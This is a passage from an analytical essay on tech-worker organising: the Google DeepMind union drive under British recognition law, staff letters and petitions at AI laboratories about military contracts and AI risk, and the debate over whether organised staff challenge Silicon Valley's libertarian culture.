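Layoffs give people a reason to want a union but make starting one riskier. Redwine told Blanc that organisers in the late 2010s had to persuade engineers that they were workers at all. She said that is no longer much of a problem, but the risk now makes people hesitate. She thought organising had fallen to perhaps its lowest point in 2024 and early 2025, and that new campaigns, mostly about AI, had begun since.

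No count covers those years well. Collective Action in Tech's archive stops too early. The decline found in Abdalla's newspaper search fits Redwine's account, but it began well before the layoffs. Union membership in computing jobs dipped in 2024 and recovered in 2025. This matches Redwine's dates, but the changes were small enough to be sampling error.

Other evidence contradicts her, at least outside the largest companies. The labour board received 3,286 petitions for union elections from all industries in the year to September 2024, 27 per cent more than the year before. Employers filed some of these because of a 2023 ruling. Microsoft laid off 1,900 people in its games business in January 2024. Activision's testers organised that March, and the *World of Warcraft* team did so in July. The New York Times Tech Guild went on strike in November.

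The games workers had Microsoft's neutrality agreement and the Times engineers already had a recognised union, while Twitter's staff had neither. Insecurity may therefore encourage organising where workers have some protection from retaliation and suppress it elsewhere. That would explain why games unions grew during Redwine's low point while engineers at Google and Meta kept quiet, though with so few cases, other explanations could also fit.

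The Alphabet Workers Union is testing whether people will organise without that protection. After Meta's layoffs in May 2026, the union's board told tech workers "Don't mourn, organize!", according to Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* (2026). Members collected signatures for a job security petition at an employee event in Mountain View. Signing a petition is much less risky than joining a union drive, and the union gave no figure for new members.

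Votes for unions by staff at the University of California and the Internet Archive are some evidence of a revival in 2026, but neither vote shows that AI was the main cause. The labour board's election records could show whether private tech companies as a whole followed the same pattern. But those records would leave out minority unions and staff letters, which account for most of the organising at the biggest companies.

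## Union drives and staff campaigns at frontier AI laboratories

Leading AI researchers have escaped much of the job insecurity that spread through the tech industry after 2022, because few people can do their work and rival companies compete to hire them. In 2026 employees of Google DeepMind in London tried to use that advantage to form what would be the first recognised union at a frontier AI laboratory. Researchers at the American laboratories have mostly relied on letters, petitions and resignations.

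### Staff letters about the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to agree without guarantees that its models would not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

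Employees of other companies objected to the same two uses. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* reports that nearly 1,000 people at Google and more than 100 at OpenAI signed a joint letter against them. In Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands*, several staff groups also demanded that Google, Microsoft and Amazon reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose their contracts with immigration agencies to workers.

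*The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) recounts that in April more than 600 Google employees went further and asked Sundar Pichai to "reject any classified workloads". They thought this was the only way to be sure that the armed forces would not use Google's AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Their reasoning is plausible, because a supplier has little chance of checking what a customer does on a secret network. In 2025 Microsoft admitted a similar difficulty in checking how the Israeli military used its cloud.

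Google signed the contract anyway at the end of April, letting the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made similar agreements. A Google spokeswoman said the company still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", but critics thought the contract gave Google few ways to enforce this. Although Google had grown since 2018, the April letter drew far fewer signatures than that year's letter against Project Maven, and it did not end a contract.

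### The DeepMind vote and Google's refusal

The union drive began in February 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to build weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by *Wired*. DeepMind's staff also had an older promise in mind. Lovely recounts that when Google bought the company in 2014, the founders accepted about half of what Facebook would have paid them. In return, they got a contract that barred military use of their technology and put any human-level AI under an independent ethics board, which met once, in 2015.

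In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition. The CWU is a British union, separate from the American CWA, and organises tech staff through its United Tech and Allied Workers branch. Only CWU members took part in the vote, as Nolan (2026) made clear in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, although many headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise. The union did not say how many people voted, so the percentage does not show how many supported recognition.

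Accounts also differ on the date of the vote. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) puts it in April, while CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts it in May. One worker who backed the union cited reports that Google was close to a deal with the Pentagon, so at least some of the members had probably decided before Google signed.

In early May the CWU and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, wrote to DeepMind's managers and gave them ten working days to recognise both unions jointly. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists the staff's demands:

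- an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US armed forces
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse, on moral grounds, to work on a project

On 19 May DeepMind turned down voluntary recognition but offered to meet the unions through ACAS, a public body that mediates workplace disputes. The meetings produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that senior managers had left the matter to personnel staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one.

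On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a British employer to recognise a union. No ruling was known by early December. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that staff would vote soon, but the committee must accept the application first. *Wired* put the proposed bargaining unit at about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, the CWU at more than 1,000 and Steinhorn at 1,200.

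### How a British union wins recognition

The legal procedure applies to employers with at least 21 workers.

1. The union writes to the employer and names the group of jobs it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to reply. If it is willing to negotiate, the two sides have 20 more working days, or longer if they agree.
2. If the talks fail, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. At least 10 per cent of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit must be members. The Employment Rights Act 2025 allows the government to lower this figure to as little as 2 per cent.
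3. The union and the employer try to agree on which jobs belong in the unit. If they cannot, the committee decides.
4. If more than half of the unit's workers are union members, the committee will usually order recognition without a vote. Otherwise it arranges a secret ballot.
5. The union wins the ballot if a majority of those who vote support it.
6. The two sides agree on how they will bargain, or the committee imposes a method.

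The 2025 Act removed two requirements for union recognition. A union no longer needs evidence, when it applies, that most of the unit would probably favour recognition. In the ballot, it now needs only a majority of those voting, and not also the votes of at least 40 per cent of everyone in the unit, so staff who don't vote no longer count, in effect, as opponents. If 500 people vote in a unit of 1,000 and 300 of them say yes, the union now wins. Under the old rule it would have lost, because 300 is only 30 per cent of the unit.

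DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of the office would vote. The law does not require this, but a union that won on a low turnout would find it harder to convince managers that it spoke for the staff.

A Meta employee in London who was organising colleagues told Tech Policy Press that they believed they needed 500 people to sign up to gain recognition. Meta has about 5,000 staff in Britain, so 500 members would be enough to apply for recognition, but winning it would still require a majority in a ballot.

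Disputes over who belongs in a bargaining unit can take months. UK staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, are organising with the same CWU branch as DeepMind's staff. Their union and Safeguard, the company that formally employs them, could not agree on whether to include managers. The case went to the Central Arbitration Committee in October 2026, and the committee planned to decide by 20 November, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). DeepMind could also contest its unit, because "product-focused roles" is a loose description of jobs at a research company.

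Staff at Rockstar, the games company behind *Grand Theft Auto*, voted against a union recognition deal in November 2026 (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*).

### The right to enter offices

Since 30 October 2026, British unions have had a legal right to enter workplaces to recruit members, and an employer that keeps refusing them can be fined up to £500,000. On 2 November, Prospect, a union for professional and technical staff, announced an access agreement with Google. It had signed one with Meta in September. Prospect can now contact Google's roughly 7,000 UK employees online and hold sessions at offices such as King's Cross, London, about joining a union.

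Google said it signed the agreement to comply with the new law, and that it wanted to preserve "the respectful, direct dialogue our culture is built on", according to Kelly (2026), in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. The agreement grants access but not recognition, so Google does not have to bargain with Prospect. But Prospect can hold meetings openly in the building, without the guest passes that organisers needed at Facebook in 2017.

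Prospect wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI to the workplace. Those aims might appeal to employees who have no strong views about the Pentagon. They might also divide Google's British staff between unions with different priorities.

### The right to refuse military work

DeepMind's organisers told colleagues in November that they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". In a statement quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), the company described the request it had rejected in May much more narrowly, as one "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now argues that the law lets staff negotiate only over such matters, not over which contracts and technologies they work on.

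The company is right about what the law can force it to do. When the Central Arbitration Committee orders recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. The American duty is broader because it also covers "other terms and conditions of employment". Recognition would give DeepMind's staff some further rights, such as consultation through their union before large layoffs, but Google could still refuse to discuss the Pentagon even if the union won the ballot by a wide margin. Google is free to discuss it, but the staff would have to pressure the company into doing so.

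A personal right to refuse military work is a more modest demand than an end to the contracts. British doctors and nurses have had a legal right since 1967 to decline to take part in abortions, and hospitals still provide abortions. If five engineers in a team of 50 refused a military project, Google could give the work to the other 45. Refusals would block the project only if nearly everyone with some essential skill refused.

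A right to refuse would also protect consciences less well at an AI laboratory than in a hospital. Google supplies Gemini, a general-purpose model, to the armed forces as well as to schools and offices. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer and cannot withhold the improvement from one of them. The right would cover an employee asked to adapt Gemini for choosing targets, but most of DeepMind's researchers never get such a request. One employee made a related point to Computer Weekly about the Israeli military. Managers had said that it used Google's AI only for administration, and the employee replied that this still made the killing cheaper and faster.

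The distinction between the two demands also matters for strikes. British law protects a strike only if the dispute is mainly about employment matters such as pay, conditions or the allocation of work. In 1977 a union at the BBC threatened to stop the broadcast of the Cup Final to South Africa in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the dispute was not about employment. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the dispute would have qualified if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. The House of Lords later doubted that a union could turn a political dispute into an employment one so easily. Still, a strike for the right to refuse would have a stronger claim to legal protection than a strike to make Google leave the Pentagon.

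Some staff have considered "research strikes", which need no formal vote. In the *Guardian*'s description, which Lovely quotes, researchers would hold back work that could significantly improve Gemini but keep making small updates so that managers would not notice. Secrecy would protect the strikers, but managers who do not know about a strike have no reason to give in to it. If managers found out, British law would offer the strikers little help, because employees dismissed during unofficial industrial action generally cannot claim unfair dismissal.

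DeepMind has so far been fairly cautious. According to staff who spoke to Steinhorn, whose article is sympathetic to them, managers at first claimed that unions were undemocratic but have since been "timid". The staff attribute this partly to Sofia Liguori, a researcher and union supporter who resigned in protest at DeepMind's military work. She published an employment contract that barred staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. DeepMind is now looking at changing the clause, including for people who have already signed it.

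### OpenAI's staff and the return of Sam Altman

American laboratories have no comparable union drive, but the most powerful collective action by AI staff took place at one of them, OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts that most of the board left and more business-minded members took over.

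No union in the industry has won anything so large so quickly. The signatories risked very little because Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who wanted to leave. OpenAI's board could have ignored a petition, but not a threat to resign that would have left the company with only about 70 employees, too few to run the laboratory.

The staff used this power on behalf of a chief executive. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. Others may have trusted Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. The episode is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that organised staff would make AI companies more careful, since several of the directors the staff forced out were worried about safety.

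### The "right to warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the next well-known letter in June 2024. By then several of OpenAI's safety researchers had resigned, including Jan Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and journalists had revealed that the company asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. The signatories wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. They asked the companies to stop using such agreements to silence people and to let staff raise concerns anonymously, according to Stars and Stripes (2024).

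The letter asked for a right to speak, which is much easier for a company to grant than giving up a product or a contract. Part of the idea became law in September 2025, when California passed Scott Wiener's AI safety act, which protects laboratory employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger. Elsewhere, companies could carry on as before. The lifetime ban on criticism that Liguori published in 2026 resembles what the letter's 13 signers had complained about two years earlier.

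### The petition to pace AI development

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down in case this became necessary. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,224 according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz).

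The many senior signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, head of safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic also endorsed the petition as a company.

A petition that a chief executive signs is not much of a challenge to management. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would let all laboratories slow down together, but did not ask any of them to slow down. A laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so its managers can favour a general slowdown and still race. By signing, staff at competing companies can usefully show one another and the government that they would accept a general slowdown, but this puts much less pressure on an employer than the DeepMind demands do.

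Other campaigns in 2026 were less comfortable for executives. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who openly challenge their executives. OpenAI's employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

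A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. Both the researchers and their opponents benefit from saying that staff are powerful. Curi notes other reasons for the change, including a public backlash and the companies' wish to shape rules they now consider inevitable. There are also limits to what executives will accept. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

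### Whether worried staff should leave or organise

Coxon's resignation was part of a wider argument about what employees should do if they think their work could end in catastrophe. In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a case for unionising. He had already criticised a strategy known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which people leave the laboratories and warn of the danger. Alexander supports a global pause in AI development but objects to campaigns that focus on getting individual people or companies to stop.

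In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should normally stop, and needs a very good reason to continue. He thinks people who quit while raising the alarm plainly have an effect, and that the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to.

A union would give employees who object to a laboratory's conduct an alternative to resigning or protesting alone. An employee who resigns on principle attracts attention briefly but loses all influence over the company and any unvested shares, and the replacement may be less worried. An employee who stays and objects alone is easy to ignore. Employees who organise can stay and make a conditional threat. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers can replace 30 who resign, but its managers have a reason to negotiate if 400 agree to stop work together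 unless the company accepts outside safety testing. Under such an agreement, nobody has to act before the others do.

The most serious objection is that a union does what its members want. In a reply to *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, one reader doubts that workers would care about safety as much as management does. The letter that restored Altman supports this doubt. Researchers hold shares that gain value when their company does well, many enjoy working on the most advanced systems, and some left Google for younger laboratories because they found it too cautious. Even if most members voted to keep going at full speed, a union could still protect the cautious minority by making them harder to fire, but this would not slow development.

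American law would not help much either. Employers there do not have to bargain over product design, and a decision to train a more powerful model probably counts as product design. A strike at OpenAI alone would also mostly benefit Google and Anthropic, which is the problem the July petition tried to solve. DeepMind's organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy their method, but the legal part of it works only in Britain.

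Organizing a union also takes time. The DeepMind drive took 21 months from its beginnings to an application for a ballot. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a couple of years has good reason to doubt that a union could arrive soon enough, and would be building the systems in the meantime, which is Mowshowitz's complaint about staying. The quickest success, at OpenAI in 2023, came without a union but depended on almost everyone agreeing.

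### What the campaigns want

| Motive | Where it is prominent | Must an employer bargain with a recognised union over it? |
|---|---|---|
| War and surveillance | Google DeepMind, Google, Amazon | Britain: no. United States: probably over work assignments, but not over contracts with customers |
| Catastrophic risk | OpenAI, Anthropic | No, in either country |
| Job security and monitoring | Meta in London, Alphabet in the United States | United States: largely. Britain: no, though it must consult the union over large layoffs |
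| Company governance | OpenAI in 2023, some staff at Anthropic | No, in either country |

Whether staff organise over military contracts or over AI's risk to humanity depends partly on their country. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that colleagues in the United States worried more about the risk to humanity, and that this might be enough to start a union movement there. The employee's impression, as an outsider, was that staff at rival Anthropic were unusually loyal to Amodei, though some were interested in organising, especially over corporate arrangements that concentrate power.

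Job insecurity drove the games unions but is nearly absent at DeepMind, which has had no layoffs for years. Its staff are not demanding higher pay either. By contrast, a Meta worker in London told Tech Policy Press that colleagues had accepted the risk of layoffs in exchange for high pay, until the company added invasive monitoring and treated them with "no dignity".

Staff in the DeepMind drive are asking for a legal procedure that covers pay, hours and holidays. They seem fairly content with those, and want influence over matters the procedure leaves out, such as Google's work for the Pentagon. This is an unusual weakness, because a colleague who supports that work, or has no opinion on it, has less reason to vote for the union than a games tester who fears the next round of job cuts. But people who organise for moral reasons may be less likely to give up in return for a pay rise.

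### Leverage as AI does more of the research

Competition for researchers pushed a few pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to embrace safety and regulation to keep their best people. Liguori believes AI companies could not withstand a strike, because their models need continuous maintenance. But managers and contractors kept the website running during the New York Times strike, which is a reason to doubt the argument about maintenance. The case is stronger for new models, because a delay could let a rival get ahead.

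JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine think AI has already weakened most tech workers. In Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), they argue that workers can find new leverage only by experimenting with workplace struggles. Lovely makes a similar argument about AI researchers, who are trying to build systems that can do AI research. If they succeed, he argues, companies will be able to replace their most expensive employees with computer chips. He expects researchers to lose their leverage before everyone else does, so he thinks they should use it now. DeepMind's organisers gave Steinhorn much the same reason for unionising soon.

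Automation may not reduce researchers' leverage steadily. Suppose a team has ten researchers, and each directs AI agents that do the work of four more people, so the team produces the work of fifty. If one researcher stops and nobody else can direct those agents, the company loses the work of five people. If a colleague can take over the agents in an afternoon, it loses the work of one person, or 2 per cent of the total. Automation could therefore strengthen researchers' position while the agents depend on someone who understands the project, then quickly weaken it once they no longer do.

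Organisers who accept this reasoning have to win protections that will outlast their leverage. The clauses in DeepMind's sale agreement and the weapons pledge did not last. British collective agreements are not usually enforceable in court, but terms that pass from them into individual employment contracts are. If a right to refuse military work became such a term, Google could not withdraw it just by changing a published policy, though the right would still be worth little to researchers the company no longer needed.

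## The argument over whether organised staff challenge libertarian culture

DeepMind's staff want a say in how Google uses their research. Silicon Valley's founders have usually kept such decisions for themselves. Observers disagree about whether such demands break with the industry's libertarian culture, reform it or leave it unchanged. Supporters of the campaigns wrote most of the long accounts, and several of these writers took part in the campaigns themselves. Free-market critics have tended to respond in editorials, interviews and company memos, so their case has to be pieced together from those sources.

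### Calling oneself a worker

In 2019 The New Republic's *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees* argued that the Californian ideology survived among executives but not among their staff. It argued that journalists had missed this because they treated executives' views as everyone's. A *New York Times* article about the 2017 survey of founders presented the results as the views of "Silicon Valley" and did not explain until the twelfth paragraph that this meant executives.

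The New Republic essay's main evidence was a change of vocabulary. Barbrook and Cameron had called tech's specialists "digital artisans", and the industry later preferred "creatives" and "entrepreneurs", terms for people who do what they love. Protesters at Google and Amazon called themselves "tech workers". People who work because they need the wage have something in common with the office janitor that "creatives" supposedly do not. The essay concluded that the new politics owed less to Ayn Rand, the novelist who celebrated heroic entrepreneurs, than to Eugene Debs, the American union leader and socialist.

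Tarnoff gave a longer account in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement* (2020). He had been involved with the Tech Workers Coalition since 2016. Some sentences in his history match the New Republic essay almost word for word, so the two are closer to a single source than to two independent ones.

Tarnoff borrows the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's idea of a "contradictory class location", a job that resembles an owner's in some ways and a worker's in others. A Google engineer has high pay, some freedom and perhaps valuable shares, but no vote on what the company builds. Tarnoff treats "entrepreneur" and "worker" as rival hypotheses that engineers test against their experience. Engineers can find evidence for either, while a janitor finds plenty for "worker".

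In Tarnoff's account, Donald Trump's election was the turning point. In December 2016 the leaders of several companies that had opposed Trump met him at Trump Tower. The day before, a group of tech employees had published the "Never Again" pledge, a promise not to build a database that identified people by race, religion or national origin. Nearly 3,000 people signed in eight days. In January 2017 more than 2,000 Google employees walked out over Trump's travel ban, but executives joined them and the staff demanded nothing of the company. Many employees later learned from the dispute over Project Maven that their managers did not share their values. Before the much larger walkout of November 2018, one of the organisers turned down a meeting with three senior executives.

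Some tech workers changed their minds about unions. A Facebook employee told Tarnoff that he had absorbed the anti-union views of investors such as Paul Graham. After helping the company's cafeteria workers, he decided that a union was "just a group of workers making demands together". His account is direct evidence of a worker abandoning part of the Californian ideology, but it is only one case.

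Susan Fowler, an engineer known for exposing sexual harassment at Uber, wondered in the *New York Times* whether the campaigns against Pentagon contracts reflected "Silicon Valley's strong libertarian leanings". *The New Republic* dismissed the idea too quickly. A consistent libertarian might well refuse to help the government watch, deport or bomb people, so an engineer could have signed the Maven letter simply because they distrusted the state.

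That reading does not cover everything the protesters wanted. Google's organisers asked for better terms for contract staff and an employee on the board. In September 2019 Amazon employees walked out, partly to demand that the company stop providing custom cloud services to fossil fuel companies, which are private customers. But these demands show what the organisers believed, and the thousands who signed a single letter may have believed something else. Tarnoff concedes that many participants prefer to talk about professional ethics or corporate responsibility, and he calls a software engineer's militancy "a fragile thing". *Tech Workers at Every Level Can Organize to Build Power* (Petcoff and Tarnoff, 2021) adds that many identify with management.

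The break is also less new than the New Republic essay implied. Tan and Redwine describe two examples that predate the term "Californian ideology": Computer People for Peace, which organised against the Vietnam War in the late 1960s, and a boycott that Polaroid workers began in 1971 over identity systems in apartheid South Africa.

If Tarnoff's theory is right, layoffs since 2022 should have made tech employees more likely to see themselves as workers, and Redwine has found that engineers now need less persuading. By the same logic, a boom could lead them to see themselves as entrepreneurs again, especially AI researchers whose shares are rising fast.

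### Reform from within

Other scholars think staff want to make the existing industry fairer. Pontus Strimling of the Institute for Futures Studies describes a new middle-class layer that uses its privileged position within capitalism to reform the system. The most detailed evidence comes from the sociologist Robert Dorschel, who published *The Social Codes of Tech Workers* in 2025.

Dorschel interviewed 52 data scientists and user experience designers in the United States and Germany between 2020 and 2022. User experience designers work out how people will use a website or app. He chose two very different occupations so he could be more confident about anything they had in common. He also analysed 188 job advertisements and course descriptions to see what kind of person employers and universities were asking for.

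In *The Social Codes and Class Identity of Tech Workers*, a review of Dorschel's book, Akhavi explains that Dorschel divided his interviewees by their attitude to tech capitalism. "Affirmative" workers supported it and "radical" ones fiercely attacked it, but most were "reformist" and favoured more government regulation. Sociologists had described the typical professional of recent decades as an "entrepreneurial self", who manages their own life like a small business. Dorschel's interviewees, by contrast, worried about inequality and diversity, protected their free time and liked ordinary pastimes such as walking the dog. Dorschel (2022) called this outlook "post-neoliberal" in *A new middle-class fraction with a distinct subjectivity*.

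Tech workers' behaviour had changed much less than their stated commitments. Mandl (2026), in *The Revolution Will Not Be Digitized*, quotes Dorschel's finding of "very little evidence of these commitments being enacted in tangible, impactful ways". Interviewees often praised unions and sympathised with gig workers but guarded their own status. Most of their activism consisted of correcting biases in data and software. Dorschel (2022), in *Tech Workers und das achtsam-moralische Selbst*, based on 40 interviews, found no genuine break with the older type of tech worker, because market thinking and individualism persisted. The job advertisements and course descriptions had hardly changed.

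Dorschel also argues that tech companies absorb moral criticism by offering employees good causes. He builds on the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello, who argued that capitalism had survived an earlier wave of criticism by offering employees more creativity and freedom. Akhavi's examples from the book include hackathons, Facebook's "Data for Good" campaign and work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. A designer who spends a weekend on a charity's website may feel better about her job without her employer giving anything up. Alignment is a doubtful example, though, because safety researchers at OpenAI still helped to fund the campaign against their own president's super PAC.

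Dorschel's sample is also open to dispute because he excluded developers, the largest occupation in software, partly to focus on newer jobs. In the surveys by Be'ery and colleagues, developers held more extreme views than other tech staff, so he may have missed some of the most radical people. Berliner Gazette's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?* draws on 17 interviews with software workers in Germany and Switzerland, who found meaning in their work and cared about how useful the product was. This helps explain why staff protest about products, but it does not establish that developers are more likely to act on their beliefs.

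Dorschel also finished his interviews before the worst layoffs, at a time when most of the people he met felt secure. He accepts that some findings may need updating. A sceptic could answer that workers who did not organise when they felt secure in 2021 are unlikely to start now that organising is riskier. But a study of typical tech workers cannot rule out a serious challenge from an atypical minority, since most social movements involve only a small share of the people they claim to represent.

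The organisers themselves may still hold some of the old faith in novelty. Nathan Schneider, the media scholar who interviewed Barbrook about the 1995 essay, calls it "innovation amnesia", the belief that new machines make old institutions irrelevant. He complains in *Tech's Turn to Trump was a Labor Story* that tech staff set up their own niche groups instead of joining established unions. That is true of the Tech Workers Coalition, but workers at Kickstarter, Alphabet and Microsoft's games studios joined established unions.

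### Owners still decide

Even if staff changed their beliefs completely, companies controlled by their owners might change little. At a New York University event, recorded in Engelberg Center's *Book Event*, Clarissa Redwine criticised the "recognition playbook" that she and JS Tan had followed, in which workers build a majority and then, in effect, ask their employer for permission to bargain before they have won anything. She said Elon Musk laid off 80 per cent of Twitter's workforce, and froze the company's code when he heard that staff were planning a strike. Musk may have had other reasons for the layoffs, but it is difficult for staff to threaten an owner who is prepared to run a company with a fifth of its workforce.

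Owners may also have learned from the conflict. *Against Tech Oligarchy*, publisher Haymarket Books' summary of Tan and Redwine's book, describes a new class consciousness among the industry's billionaires.

Travaglini (2026), in *Debugging a private free-for-all*, a report on a talk about the book in Oakland, adds that unions are badly suited to what tech staff want. He calls a recognised union a truce, in which workers get better pay and benefits and managers keep control over how the company invests its money. But investment decisions first moved many organisers to act, so a union could win all it asked for on pay and benefits and still disappoint them. Tan had recoiled from writing software that helped Microsoft's customers drill for oil, and Redwine's colleagues wanted to protect Kickstarter's mission from its founder.

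Travaglini, who works in tech, thinks managers could not give way on investment even if they wanted to, because their duty to investors pushes them to take profitable contracts. This overstates the pressure on them, because American courts rarely overrule directors' business decisions, and investors did not abandon Google when it gave up Project Maven.

Schneider thinks the movement is stronger. He argues that tech's leaders turned right because they wanted more power over their workers, so the organising must have worried them. But a backlash is a poor measure of strength, since employers may also crush a weak movement because it is easy. The evidence that staff unrest changed executives' politics is also mixed. Concessions are a better measure. Google gave up forced arbitration, and Greg Brockman held back $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected to his donations.

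Whether organised staff challenge libertarian culture depends largely on what counts as a challenge. A founder's authority rests partly on legal control and partly on employees' belief that founders know best. Staff who no longer believe this have changed the culture even if they lose every dispute, although people who keep losing may eventually stop trying.

Schneider's long-term remedy is companies owned by their workers or users. He helps run Start.coop, which supports new companies of this kind. The most promising ones struggle to raise even $1 million through crowdfunding, while competitors get tens of millions from venture capitalists. He wants public finance for them, modelled on the 1936 Rural Electrification Act, which enabled hundreds of customer-owned electricity companies to borrow. The new companies will not rival Google soon, but they would let staff make decisions as owners.

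### The market-minded critique

A *Wall Street Journal* editorial, quoted by *The New Republic*, condemned "the rise of campus-style political activism among Silicon Valley employees". Marc Andreessen has made a similar complaint about radical graduates. The charge is that highly paid professionals are imposing their morality on colleagues, customers and voters who never agreed to it. An engineer on $250,000 a year can easily afford to turn down a defence contract, but the country's elected government decided that it needed the software.

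This argument has some merit. Dorschel, quoted by Akhavi, writes that tech workers long "to be simultaneously middle-class wealthy and morally worthy", and he worries that they use moral attitudes to set themselves apart from other classes. Protests can also represent a small part of the staff. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were about 5 per cent of Alphabet's employees. Other staff disagreed with the left, including James Damore, a Google engineer who used the company's mailing lists in 2017 to circulate a memo against its diversity programmes.

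But staff have also campaigned about their own working conditions. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common subject in Abdalla's count of actions at Google and Microsoft. In spring 2019 Google shortened the contracts of 34 temporary workers who had helped to create the personality of its voice assistant. More than 900 Google employees signed a letter of protest, according to Tarnoff, and the company promised better minimum standards for its American contract staff. Calling a protest moralistic also does not show that the contract it opposes is a good one. The executives who sign contracts are unelected too, and there are fewer of them than there are protesters. Their authority comes from the company's owners, so the argument returns to whether owners should decide.

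The other market-minded objection is that unions slow innovation, which is close to Robert Noyce's reason for keeping them out of Intel. *Is American Liberalism Splitting in Silicon Valley?*, from the conservative Capital Research Center, used the 2017 survey of founders to predict a rift between tech's market-friendly liberals and the Democratic Party's union wing.

Economists make this argument more precisely. A company pays for research before it knows the result, so a union can wait for a success and then demand a share. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has an even chance of earning $24 million or nothing. It earns $12 million on average, so it is worth doing. If the company expects a union to take a fifth of the earnings, its average return falls to $9.6 million, which is less than the cost, so it should not start the project.

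There is some evidence that unions reduce innovation. Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared American companies where unions had narrowly won elections with companies where they had narrowly lost. Three years later, the companies with a new union were producing 8.7 per cent fewer patents. However, these elections took place long before the recent union drives in tech and mostly in quite different industries, and patents are a crude measure of innovation.

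Google's walkout organisers asked for employee representation on the board, and German evidence suggests that this does not reduce investment. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended a requirement for new stock corporations to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. Companies formed shortly before the reform had to keep their worker representatives, and if anything they invested more than those formed after it.

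Top AI researchers can also demand a share of a company's success without a union by threatening to leave for a rival. Not everyone sees slower innovation as a drawback, either. Scott Alexander's case for unions at AI laboratories depends on the hope that organised staff would make the companies more cautious.

### Whether a libertarian can accept a union

Libertarians need not oppose unions as such, because people who are each free to stop working for an employer are also free to agree to stop together. Friedrich Hayek, the economist whose *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) influenced many libertarians, accepted unions as voluntary associations but objected to their power over people who had not consented.

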